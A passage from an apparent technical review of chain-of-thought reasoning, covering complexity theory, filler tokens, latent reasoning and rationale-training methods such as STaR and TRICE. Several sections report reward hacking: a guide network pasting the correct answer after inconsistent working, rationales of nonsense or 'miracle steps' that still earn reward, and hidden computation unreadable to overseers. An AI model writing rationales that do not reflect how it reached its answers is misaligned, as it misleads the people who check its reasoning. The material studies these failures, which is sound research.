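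Without a rationale, the model can still save time by working in parallel. It can combine the first two swaps into one rearrangement of the cups and the last two into another, then combine the results. Eight swaps take three such rounds and a thousand take ten. The number of rounds still grows with the list while the number of layers stays fixed, so any given network will fail on a long enough list, unless some better method needs the same number of rounds for every list.

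Complexity theorists believe that no such method exists. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input length n (for example, as n² or n³). The gates may take any number of inputs, and some output the majority value. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their gates take at most two inputs and their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as the rounds of pairing do. Theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, and the rearrangement problem is among the hardest in NC¹.

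In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a problem of this kind, where the task was to compose a series of rearrangements of five items. Models that answered directly usually scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5, while models that wrote out the partial results did well.

Li and colleagues tested whether the partial results helped only because they gave the model more to learn from. They trained other models to predict the same partial results at the positions of the input tokens, without feeding them back in. These models did better than those trained on answers alone. Models that wrote the results and then used them as input did better still on all three serial problems, and the difference was very large for networks with few layers.

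### What the theorems assume and prove

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, prove a result about ordinary school arithmetic. To keep every number a single token, they calculate modulo a prime. Modulo 11, for example, a model might write

(2 + 3) × 4 − 6 = 5 × 4 − 6 = 9 − 6 = 3

with one operation per step and everything else copied. They assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and that the network's numbers have a precision of about log n bits for an input of length n. Then, for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on the network's width, some expressions are too long for the network to evaluate directly. Yet a network with five layers and a constant width can write the step-by-step solution for expressions of any given length. They prove the same pair of results for systems of linear equations, where four layers are enough.

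How much a rationale adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked this out in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* for networks whose precision grows with log n, and Li and colleagues did so for networks with fixed precision. The table combines their results. L contains the problems a computer can solve with only about log n memory, P contains those it can solve in polynomial time, and AC⁰ is TC⁰ without majority gates.

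| Tokens written before the answer | Precision grows with log n | Fixed precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within TC⁰ | Within AC⁰ |
| About log n | Within L | Still within AC⁰ |
| About n | Any machine with a fixed number of states | Any circuit with about n gates |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | Exactly the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve |

Li and colleagues explain the second row in terms of circuits. There are only n different strings of log₂ n binary tokens, so a circuit can work through every possible rationale in parallel and keep the one that the model would have written. Writing a rationale this short therefore adds nothing that parallel computation could not do. Merrill and Sabharwal also could not name a concrete reasoning problem on which about log n steps would help.

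For the lower rows, the proofs construct networks that write one result per token. In Li and colleagues' smallest example, a circuit computes NOT x₁, then takes the AND of the result and x₂. The rationale is the value of each gate in turn, so for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it reads 1, 1. At each step the network looks up the two values that the next gate needs and writes the gate's output. The network's position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence, store the circuit's wiring, so each problem and each input length may need a different network. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid that by simulating a general-purpose computer step by step, but they idealise the transformer in other ways, such as having each attention head average equally over the positions it selects.

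These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't determine whether a particular model with dozens of layers can handle a list of forty swaps in one pass. They also show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. Feng and colleagues tested whether it does on small models trained from scratch. With rationales in the training data, three-layer networks were almost perfect on arithmetic, equations and two other tasks, even when a solution ran to about 500 tokens. Networks trained on answers alone mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, and extra layers usually helped but did not close the gap.

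### Facts that never appear together

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the statistical explanation, using a question about the climate of France's capital as an example. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but a page about a country rarely describes its capital's climate. A model trained on such pages has learned both links but may never have seen them combined. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" lets it use the links it has learned.

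Call the three variables A, B and C, where A plays the part of the question, B the rationale and C the answer. If B screens off A from C, then

p(C | A) = Σ_B p(B | A) · p(C | B)

This is the sum over rationales, except that the answer depends on the question only through the rationale. Suppose A, B and C are each either yes or no, A is yes half the time, B agrees with A 90% of the time, and C agrees with B 80% of the time. If A is yes, the probability that C is yes is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

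Suppose a model is trained on texts that mention A with B, or B with C, but never A with C. Asked directly for the probability of C given A, it gives 0.5, because it has seen no text linking the two. Prystawski and colleagues also assume that training pulls every probability somewhat towards an even split. If the pull moves each learned value a tenth of the way to 0.5, the model gives 0.86 instead of 0.9 for B, and 0.77 or 0.23 instead of 0.8 or 0.2 for C, depending on B. Going through B then yields 0.86 × 0.77 + 0.14 × 0.23 = 0.69. The true value is 0.74, so the direct estimate is off by 0.24 and the chained one by 0.05. They prove that, for any two variables in a chain that are not neighbours, going through the variables between them gives a smaller bias than estimating directly.

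They tested the idea on ten networks of 100 yes-or-no variables each, and trained a small transformer on a million texts from each network. A text listed the values of variables that lay close together in the network. Some strongly related pairs never occurred in the same text, and the test was to estimate one member of such a pair from the other. Prystawski and colleagues averaged over ten sampled sets of intermediate variables, much as self-consistency samples several rationales. Four results bear on why rationales help:

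- Going through intermediate variables was significantly more accurate than estimating directly, even when the model chose the variables itself.
- Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help.
- Intermediate variables gave no substantial gain when each text contained almost all the variables, or when the variables in a text were close together in a different network from the one that produced their values.
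- For strongly related pairs that did occur together in training, the direct estimate was already close to perfect.

The climate question needs only one intermediate step, so depth is unlikely to be the obstacle, but the swaps need depth no matter how many examples the model has trained on. The two explanations are compatible, and both probably apply to hard mathematics problems. Prystawski and colleagues caution that their setting is a world of simple propositions and fits zero-shot prompting better than prompts with solved examples.

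### Text without content

Extra computation alone may not explain the benefit, since a row of dots did not help when Wei and colleagues tried it in 2022. According to Li and colleagues' theory, this is because a dot can't carry an intermediate result back to the bottom of the network. But the dots still give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found a problem where this is enough. The input is a list such as 05, 75, 22, 13, and the question is whether three of the entries sum to a multiple of ten in every digit position. Here the last three do, since 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. With twelve entries of three digits each, a four-layer transformer that answered immediately was right 66% of the time, close to chance. With a row of dots before the answer, it was right 100% of the time. The model can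 add up one pair of entries at each dot, all in parallel, and the next layer can look for a third entry that completes the sum.

The models learned this only with particular training data. Half the texts had dots, and the other half had written rationales that listed the sums of the pairs, a calculation that can be divided among the dots. With only dots in the training data, accuracy stayed at about 71%, the same as with no dots. When later steps in the written rationales depended on earlier ones, the dots gave no benefit in eight of nine runs. Pfau and colleagues also point out that a transformer with a polynomial number of dots is still within TC⁰, so dots can't replace the written steps in the cup problem if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

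*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows that dots fail on an even simpler problem, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The proof covers an idealised transformer in which each attention head attends to a single position. A rationale about as long as the string is enough, but the number of dots would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the string's length.

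Models from 2023, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than without it. Some larger models now do better with filler, without being trained to use it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (*Reading Between the Dots*, 2026) put filler between the question and the answer for two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question.

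To test whether the answer depended on the filler, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts. They copied the hidden states at the dots from one run into the other and changed nothing else. The answer to the question the states came from rose from about 96th place among the model's candidates to about 11th, and became the output in 13% of cases. Both runs had the same row of dots, so only the hidden states could have caused the change.

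This hidden work differs from written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues decoded the model's internal states while DeepSeek V3 solved the equations. With a written rationale, each intermediate value appeared just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in the same order across layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. So dots seem to give the model more room for a single pass rather than a series of steps. They also don't help with most tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) gave frontier models up to 1,000 counting tokens after the question and found practically no effect averaged over a range of benchmarks, although repeating the question helped some models moderately.

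### Vectors in place of words

A written token carries little information, because the network's last layer computes thousands of numbers but the model passes on only one choice from its vocabulary. In *latent reasoning*, the model instead feeds a vector computed by its last layer straight back in as the next input, does this a few times, and then answers in words. *ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces p(a | q, r) with p(a | q, z), where the answer depends on the question and a sequence of vectors z.

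In the best-known method, Coconut, the question fixes z, so the sum over rationales has a single term and the method amounts to a direct answer from a deeper network. *ReGuLaR* instead samples each vector from a distribution, which restores a sum over many possible z. The argument about depth applies to both methods, because both feed their results back into the first layer. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that networks with such a loop can perform every deterministic computation that a written rationale allows, in the same number of rounds. In practice, according to Wang, Liu and colleagues, earlier latent methods were much less accurate than written rationales.

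Researchers have decoded intermediate results from these vectors and taken this as evidence of reasoning. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested that inference in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They trained small GPT-2 models with Coconut and CODI, another latent method, on GSM8K and on a task of following links through a graph. They also trained a control with learned "pause" tokens, which occupy the same positions as the vectors but feed nothing back. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent, with the vectors or pauses in place and with them deleted at test time.

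| Model | Graph task | Same, with thoughts deleted | GSM8K | Same, with thoughts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rationale | 79.0 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

On the graph task, the vectors made no difference to accuracy, and the pause tokens did nearly as well as Coconut. On arithmetic, Coconut lost most of its accuracy without the vectors. The patterns that others had decoded appeared on both tasks and in control models. Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". Their results come from small models. Deleting the vectors may also push a model into a state it never encountered in training, so the 7.7% could overstate how much Coconut normally relies on them.

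### Where rationales raise accuracy

Both explanations predict large gains on problems with many dependent steps and small ones on questions that call for a single fact. Test results broadly fit this prediction. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies, including a 2024 meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, that found substantial gains on mathematics and little gain or even losses on recalling facts. In the paper's own tests of seven models on 15 benchmarks, prompting for a rationale brought little or no gain on a substantial share of the tasks. It could also help one model and hurt another on the same benchmark, so the benefit depends on the model as well as the task. This also fits the explanations, since a model with more layers or better training data can answer more questions directly.

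Neither explanation accounts for the cases where a rationale lowers accuracy, but the chain of A, B and C shows one way this can happen. Suppose a model has learned p(C | A) correctly. When A is yes, it always answers yes and is right 74% of the time. If it instead samples a value for B and then gives the likelier value of C, it picks the less likely value of B in one run out of ten and then answers no. Its accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26, or about 69%, because a single rationale commits it to one value of B, while the direct answer averages over both. This may be why a vote over several sampled rationales made up for PaLM's loss on e-SNLI. Long rationales also give errors more chances to occur. If each of twenty steps is independently right 95% of the time, all twenty are right only 36% of the time.

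Xia and colleagues try to predict whether a rationale will help before generating it. They let the model start an ordinary reply and measure its uncertainty about each of the first 64 tokens. Uncertainty tended to fall on tasks where a rationale helps, and to rise or fluctuate on tasks where it doesn't. A simple rule based on this signal chose between a direct answer, an ordinary reply and a full rationale, and used 16–55% fewer tokens at similar accuracy. But their most accurate version also generates a direct answer and then uses the correct answer to choose between the two, which is impossible in real use.

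### What the gain implies about the answer

If a model can solve a problem only by writing a rationale, something it computes while writing must reach the answer. For a long serial problem, theory narrows down what that is. Hidden states pass only upwards through the layers, so a result at the top can return to the bottom only through the choice of the next token. The tokens must therefore carry the ball's position from one swap to the next, which is also why replacing the rationale with dots fails.

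But the tokens don't have to carry it in a form a reader would recognise. A model trained to write "plum" for position 5, "fig" for 1 and "pear" for 3 could solve the cup problem with the rationale "plum, fig, fig, pear". Its answer would depend on the rationale just as much as before, though none of the words would refer to cups. For problems that split into parallel parts, the tokens need not carry any information. Pfau and colleagues point out that in such cases a rationale in fluent English could even describe reasoning unrelated to the computation behind the answer.

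In the statistical explanation, the benefit depends more on the ordinary meaning of the rationale's words. A model that has learned about the climate of Paris from pages containing the word "Paris" gains from writing that word, but not from writing "plum". The answer should therefore depend on the rationale's content if the model can't combine the two facts internally. If it can, or if it has already learned the answer, neither explanation gives a reason to expect that the answer depends on the rationale.

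## How are rationales learned when only the correct answers are known?

If some problems can only be solved by writing a rationale first, a model has to learn which rationales work. People can write example rationales, but this is expensive, and large datasets usually contain only questions q and their correct answers a. The training methods below therefore treat the rationale r as an unobserved variable that the model has to fill in.

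### Averaging over the rationales that reach the answer

The natural goal is to make the correct answer more probable after summing over rationales. Training raises log p(a | q) in small steps along its gradient, written ∇, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters. For any positive quantity f, ∇f = f · ∇ log f. Applying this rule to the marginal and then to each term of the sum gives

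∇ log p(a | q) = Σᵣ ∇p(r, a | q) / p(a | q)

= Σᵣ [p(r, a | q) / p(a | q)] · ∇ log p(r, a | q)

= Σᵣ p(r | q, a) · ∇ log p(r, a | q)

The ratio in square brackets is the posterior over rationales, so the gradient is an average over all rationales, each weighted by its probability given the answer. In the cafeteria example, training on the answer 9 gives the two good rationales, B and C, weights of 0.54 and 0.42, and the misreading, A, a weight of 0.04. When the last line of r determines the answer, as in the set-up of Phan and colleagues, the gradient on the right reduces to ∇ log p(r | q).

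One rationale drawn from the posterior would give an unbiased estimate of this average, so nobody would have to compute the sum. But a model can't easily draw from the posterior, because it writes from left to right and the answer comes last. By Bayes' rule, the right probability for the next token t is

p(t | q, text so far, a) = p(t | q, text so far) · p(a | q, text so far, t) / p(a | q, text so far)

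The first factor on the right is the ordinary next-token probability. The other two are the probabilities of reaching a from partway through a rationale, and each is a sum over every possible continuation.

One shortcut is to put the answer in the prompt and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, used the same identity to pick tokens that make the answer more probable, and approximated the left side with a prompt of this kind. They report that the result hardly depends on whether the prompt contains the correct answer, a random one or none at all. The method can therefore be used at test time, when the answer is unknown, and it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on the 2024 AIME competition from 40.8% to 56.7%. But this insensitivity to the answer counts against the approximation, because the true posterior probability of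 the misreading is 0.04 if the answer is 9 and 0.93 if the answer is 27.

Rejection sampling gives exact draws from the model's distribution over rationales given the question and the correct answer. The model writes rationales from the question alone, and only those that reach the right answer are kept. Each kept rationale takes 1/p(a | q) attempts on average, which is 20 for a question that the model solves 5% of the time and 10,000 for one that it solves once in 10,000 tries.

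### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, combined rejection with the shortcut. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs about ten solved examples with rationales and a large set of questions with answers. It repeats four steps:

1. Put the solved examples before each question and let the model write a rationale and an answer by greedy decoding.
2. Keep the rationale if the answer is correct.
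3. If it is wrong, ask again with the correct answer as a hint, for instance by writing "(CORRECT)" beside the right option. Keep the new rationale if it reaches that answer, and delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept, then use that copy to write the next round of rationales.

The loop stops when accuracy no longer rises. Zelikman and colleagues call the third step rationalization. Without it, a question the model gets wrong contributes nothing to training. In the cafeteria example, greedy decoding produces the misreading and the answer 27, so the second step discards that rationale. Given 9 as a hint, the model might write 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and it would then train on this text as if it had solved the question without the hint.

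They tested the method on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Accuracy in per cent:

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, solved examples with rationales in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, this nearly matched the 73.0% accuracy of a GPT-3 model about 30 times larger that had been fine-tuned to answer directly. The hints helped most on addition. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. Without them, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next. The hints added little on GSM8K, since the model could rarely justify an answer that it could not find on its own.

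Sampling more rationales at a higher temperature to get more training data made the models worse. More of the correct answers came with incorrect reasoning, and on addition problems the written steps degenerated into meaningless text.

### Hard questions count for less

Zelikman and colleagues point out that STaR approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is simply the probability of the correct answer, p(a | q), which I shorten to p. By the rule above, its gradient is

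∇p = p · ∇ log p

This is the gradient from the start of the section, multiplied by p. A question that the model solves 5% of the time gets a weight of 0.05, and one that it solves 90% of the time gets 0.90, 18 times as much. The factor p appears because the model produces more correct answers to easier questions. In a hundred attempts at each question, about 5 rationales for the hard one pass the filter and about 90 for the easy one. Phan and colleagues argue that a model trained this way may fail to improve on questions it cannot yet solve.

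The easy question changes the model less than 18 times as much as the hard one, even though its weight p is 18 times as large, because ∇ log p is larger for hard questions. Suppose a single parameter s controls the chance of success through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Then ∇ log p = 1 − p, which is 0.95 for the hard question and 0.10 for the easy one. Multiplying by p gives 0.048 and 0.09. The hard question's gradient is therefore 9.5 times as large as the easy one's under log p, but only about half as large under p.

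### TRICE

Phan and colleagues' own method, TRICE, keeps the logarithm and so weights all questions equally. It stores one rationale for each question. In every round, the current model samples a new rationale at temperature 1 for each question in a batch. The new rationale replaces the stored one only if it reaches the correct answer. Training then makes the stored rationales more probable, and skips questions for which the model has not yet found a correct rationale.

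This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a difficult distribution by proposing changes to a current sample and accepting or rejecting them. The standard rule accepts a proposal r′ in place of r with probability

min(1, p(a | q, r′) / p(a | q, r))

When the last line determines the answer, both probabilities are 0 or 1, so the rule reduces to accepting every correct proposal. A question that the model solves 5% of the time gets a new rationale only about once every 20 rounds, but it still contributes to training each time it comes up. However, its stored rationale comes from an older version of the model, which biases the gradient.

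TRICE also learns from incorrect rationales by using a *control variate*, a quantity that averages zero and is subtracted to reduce noise. The average of ∇ log p(r | q) over rationales sampled from the model is zero because their probabilities always add up to one, so they can't all rise together. TRICE therefore subtracts β · ∇ log p(r′ | q) from each update, where r′ is the proposed rationale and β is roughly the share of proposals that are currently correct. If β is 0.9, a correct proposal gets a weight of 0.1, while an incorrect one gets a weight of −0.9 and the stored rationale gets a positive weight. The noise shrinks towards zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy on the training questions.

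Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a short sequence of input vectors placed before each question. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks, most with just 150 training questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with one greedy rationale and then with a vote over 40 samples.

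| Training method | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote | BIG-Bench Hard, greedy | BIG-Bench Hard, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 19.4 | – | 70.4 | – |
| Human rationales | 58.6 | 73.8 | – | – |
| STaR | 53.5 | 60.1 | 62.0 | 62.1 |
| Rejection sampling, four attempts | 77.9 | 87.0 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| TRICE without control variate | 72.8 | 81.5 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| TRICE | 74.7 | 82.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 |
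| TRICE, starting from human examples | 77.7 | 86.6 | 76.7 | 77.6 |

TRICE did better than STaR on both benchmarks. On GSM8K, it eventually found a correct rationale for 98.8% of the training questions, compared with 80.2% for STaR. It also beat training on human rationales. Phan and colleagues suggest that such training mostly teaches the model to imitate how people phrase a solution, which takes far more information to specify than the reasoning itself.

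In the table, plain rejection sampling scored slightly higher than TRICE on GSM8K, although the paper's discussion lists it among the methods that TRICE outperforms. On BIG-Bench Hard, training the model to answer directly beat STaR, rejection sampling and the simpler version of TRICE. These methods can only strengthen rationales that the model already writes occasionally. On a multi-step arithmetic task, TRICE scored 2% when it started from rationales the model had generated itself and 59% when it started from human examples.

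### The guide that pasted in the answer

Before settling on TRICE, Phan and colleagues tried to learn the posterior with a second network, called a *guide*. The guide takes the question and the correct answer as input and has distribution g(r | q, a). The method, reweighted wake-sleep, samples several rationales from the guide, gives each one that leads to the correct answer a weight of p(r | q) / g(r | q, a), rescales the weights to add up to one, and trains both networks on the weighted rationales. If the guide matched the posterior exactly, all the weights would be equal.

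The first problem was that the rationales shrank, sometimes to nothing. The weight is a product with one factor per token. If the two networks differ at all, most of these factors are slightly below 1, and a small sample usually misses the rare large ones. If a typical factor is 0.98, a rationale of 20 tokens gets a weight of 0.67 and one of 100 tokens gets 0.13. Short rationales therefore got larger weights, and both networks learned to write shorter and shorter ones.

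Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but then the guide, the helper model described earlier, learned to paste in the answer. Its working for the house-flipping problem ended in a loss, but its final answer was the correct profit.

The switch was abrupt. The guide diverged from the ordinary model by 0.61 nats before the answer section and by 42.5 nats within it. A nat is a factor of e, about 2.7, so the guide typically made its working less than twice as probable as the ordinary model would have, and its final answer about 10¹⁸ times as probable. A guide that reasoned backwards from the answer would have diverged earlier, at the step where the solver has to decide what a 150% increase applies to.

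Samples with pasted answers should get low weights, because the ordinary model would hardly ever write such an ending. But the weights are rescaled to add up to one within each batch, so if every correct sample in a batch has a pasted answer, both networks train on pasted answers.

### A lower bound

Zhou and colleagues also train a guide, within a framework called variational inference. It replaces log p(a | q) with a quantity that is never larger and is easier to estimate. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

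log p(a | q) ≥ Σᵣ g(r | q, a) · log p(a | q, r) − KL(g(r | q, a) ‖ p(r | q))

The first term is high when the guide's rationales lead to the correct answer. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises rationales that the ordinary model would be unlikely to write. The gap between the two sides is the divergence of the guide from the true posterior, so a guide closer to the posterior gives a tighter bound.

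In the cafeteria example, log p(a | q) for the answer 9 is −0.61. A guide that always generates rationale B gives a bound of −1.22, because it never generates C. A guide that generates B and C equally often gives −0.66, and one that matches the posterior gives −0.61, the true value. When the guide doesn't match the posterior, averaging over several rationales inside the logarithm can tighten the bound.

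Like Phan and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues faced the risk that the guide would leak the answer into the rationale. They addressed it by changing the guide's training data. The ordinary model writes rationales without seeing the answer, and the guide learns to reproduce them with the answer as a hint, giving more weight to those that more often lead to a correct answer. A rationale with a pasted answer can then enter the guide's training data only if the ordinary model wrote it. They also replaced the product of token factors with its geometric mean, which reduces noise but introduces some bias.

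They started from about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems, each with a long rationale written by one of two stronger reasoning models. They fine-tuned a model on these rationales, then had the guide write eight new ones per problem and added the best to the training data. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 51.4% with the original rationales alone to 55.7%. On five sets of programming, science and general questions, it rose from 40.4% to 46.1%. The hint seems to have mattered a great deal, because when the added rationales came from a model without it, the averages were 48.2% and 37.8%, lower than with the original data alone. But these experiments don't show that a model can learn to reason from answers alone, because the starting data already contained full rationales.

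### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn mainly from rewards for correct answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places self-consistency, STaR and today's reinforcement learning in a single line of methods that sample many rationales and use the ones that succeed. It also warns that a program that checks answers may give no reward to a correct solution in an unexpected format.

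With a reward of 1 or 0, the objective is again p, and its gradient is p · ∇ log p. In practice, the training software subtracts the average reward, so a correct rationale gets a weight of 1 − p and an incorrect one −p. TRICE's control variate gives new rationales the same weights when β equals p. TRICE also uses a stored rationale, which contributes whenever the new one is incorrect. This addition accounts for the whole difference between raising p and raising log p.

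GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of outputs for each question and also divides the rewards by their standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). Zhou and colleagues show that this changes the weight on ∇ log p from p to √(p/(1 − p)), which still favours easy questions. They describe the bias towards easy questions as previously unnoticed, but Phan and colleagues had derived it for STaR two years earlier. The last two columns below multiply the weights by 1 − p, as in the example with a single parameter.

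| Objective | Weight if p = 0.05 | Weight if p = 0.90 | Pull if p = 0.05 | Pull if p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| p (plain reward) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.048 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 0.23 | 3.0 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

By this measure GRPO treats the two questions almost evenly. The bigger difficulty for hard questions is that a group may contain no correct output, in which case all the rewards are equal and the question contributes nothing. With eight outputs and a 5% chance of success for each, this happens in about two groups out of three.

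### The missing term

All these objectives depend on the rationale only through the probability of the correct answer after it, so none requires the answer to follow from the steps. If the model misreads 20 as 2, works out 27 and then writes 9 anyway, it gets the same reward as for a sound derivation of 9, and training makes the whole output more probable.

If the model can answer from the question alone, so that the correct answer is equally probable after every rationale, the posterior p(r | q, a) equals p(r | q). The average of ∇ log p(r | q) is then zero, for the reason given above, so the objective doesn't favour any rationale over another. Training can still raise p(a | q, r), possibly by strengthening a shortcut from the question to the answer.

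The easier an answer is to guess, the more bad rationales pass the filter. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and always gets those right, and otherwise writes nonsense and guesses. With two options, it is right 70% of the time, and 43% of the rationales it keeps are nonsense. With five options, 23% of the kept rationales are nonsense. Zelikman and colleagues found that two-choice tasks yield many poor rationales, and they left open how to filter them out.

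Phan and colleagues built their starting prompt for one such task, judging whether an argument is valid, from random rationales that had reached the right answer. A rationale can pass this test with poor reasoning. One argument in the prompt runs: no expert on the football club Young Boys is a former fan of Real Betis, and no friend of Dynamo Kyiv is an expert on Young Boys, so no friend of Dynamo Kyiv is a former fan of Real Betis. The rationale correctly concludes that the argument is invalid, but it says only that someone can be a friend of Dynamo Kyiv without being an expert on Young Boys, and never mentions Real Betis.

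A further problem arose in some of Zelikman and colleagues' experiments, which also included hints during fine-tuning. The model appeared to learn that the hinted answer is always correct. Asked where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, but "therefore" chose the train station, which the dataset marks as correct.

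Free-form numerical answers are harder to guess, but errors in a rationale can still cancel. A model trained with TRICE had to find the length of Samantha's surname, given that it is three letters shorter than Bobbie's, and that Bobbie's would be twice as long as Jamie Grey's if it lost two letters. The model counted five letters in "Grey" instead of four, doubled this to 10, forgot to add the two letters back, and subtracted three to get 7, the correct answer.

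### What this training does to rationales

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, measured how often such flaws occur in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they had trained on correct answers alone. Given up to 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, the model reached the right answer at least once on 57.9% of the problems, but on only 26.7% when its reasoning also had to pass a check by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human annotators sorted the flawed solutions into six types, including the "miracle step", in which the correct result appears suddenly after confused or irrelevant working.

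Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had access to these answers. They made it answer without any rationale and collected its 64 most probable answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This fits the model using a shortcut, perhaps through memorised solutions, but 64 guesses is a lot, and they accept that the link to memorisation is only a correlation.

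When they instead rewarded the model for meeting a list of criteria specific to each problem, the share of problems with at least one verified solution rose to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Harmless slips became more common, probably because the solutions were longer. Both models had been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows that rewarding answers alone leaves flaws in place, but not that it creates them. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) still trained on final answers but dropped correct outputs whose steps a separate model judged to be weak, which improved both the answers and the reasoning.

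In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle and scored its rationales before and after training. One score measures how much the probability of the final answer changes when the rationale is cut short. For the other, they removed the answer from the rationale and asked a second model to work it out from the rest, once with the question and once without. If the two answers agree, the question adds nothing to the rationale.

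The first score fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17, even though training generally improved accuracy. On a task about rotating and cropping grids of numbers, for example, the rationales shrank to vague plans that left out the intermediate grids. Both scores reliably rose only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Because the first score averages over every point at which the rationale could be cut, a rationale that finds the answer early and then checks it will score low even if the model needed the working.

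Yu and colleagues therefore also trained the model to answer these puzzles directly, without a rationale. On the tasks where both scores had ended up low, direct answering did about as well as writing a rationale, and slightly better on average. On the others, writing a rationale raised the score by about 18 points. The rationales were poorest where the model did not need them, as one would expect if the reward does not favour better rationales once the model can answer from the question alone.

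## Does the answer depend on the rationale that was written?

A model that can solve a puzzle without a rationale may write one and not use it. Researchers test for this by changing the rationale while leaving the question the same. In some experiments the answer almost never changes, and in others it usually follows the altered text. Much of the difference comes from how hard the question is for the model.

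### What a changed or unchanged answer means

If someone changes the first step of the cafeteria rationale from 23 − 20 = 3 to 23 − 20 = 4, and the model continues with 4 + 6 = 10 and answers 10, the altered step caused the new answer. The model therefore uses the text of its rationale as input. But the question may also influence the answer without going through the rationale, or may have influenced which rationale the model wrote. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the step has the same meaning in the model's computation as it does for a reader.

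If the model still answers 9, there are at least three possible explanations:

- *A shortcut.* The model computes the answer from the question and doesn't use the step.
- *A corrected error.* The model writes "wait, 23 − 20 is 3", or just continues with 3 + 6 = 9. The answer then does depend on the rationale, but on the part written after the edit.
- *An easy question.* The model can reach 9 with or without the step. In the ordinary run it may have used the step, the question or both, and either would have been enough.

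Choosing between these explanations requires knowing whether the model could continue writing after the edit and how well it answers without a rationale.

### Four ways to alter a rationale

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model trained as a dialogue assistant. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 rationales for each question, averaging four sentences each. A closing prompt then asked for the single most likely answer. In one question, 30% of all Huhulians own at least one TV, 24% of those own at least four, and the model must find what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. In its rationale, the model multiplied 0.30 by 0.24 and reached the correct option, 7.2%.

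They altered the rationales in four ways:

- *Early answering* cuts the rationale off after some sentence and asks for the answer. The model might have to answer the TV question after writing only that 30% own a TV. If it already chooses 7.2%, the remaining sentences made no difference.
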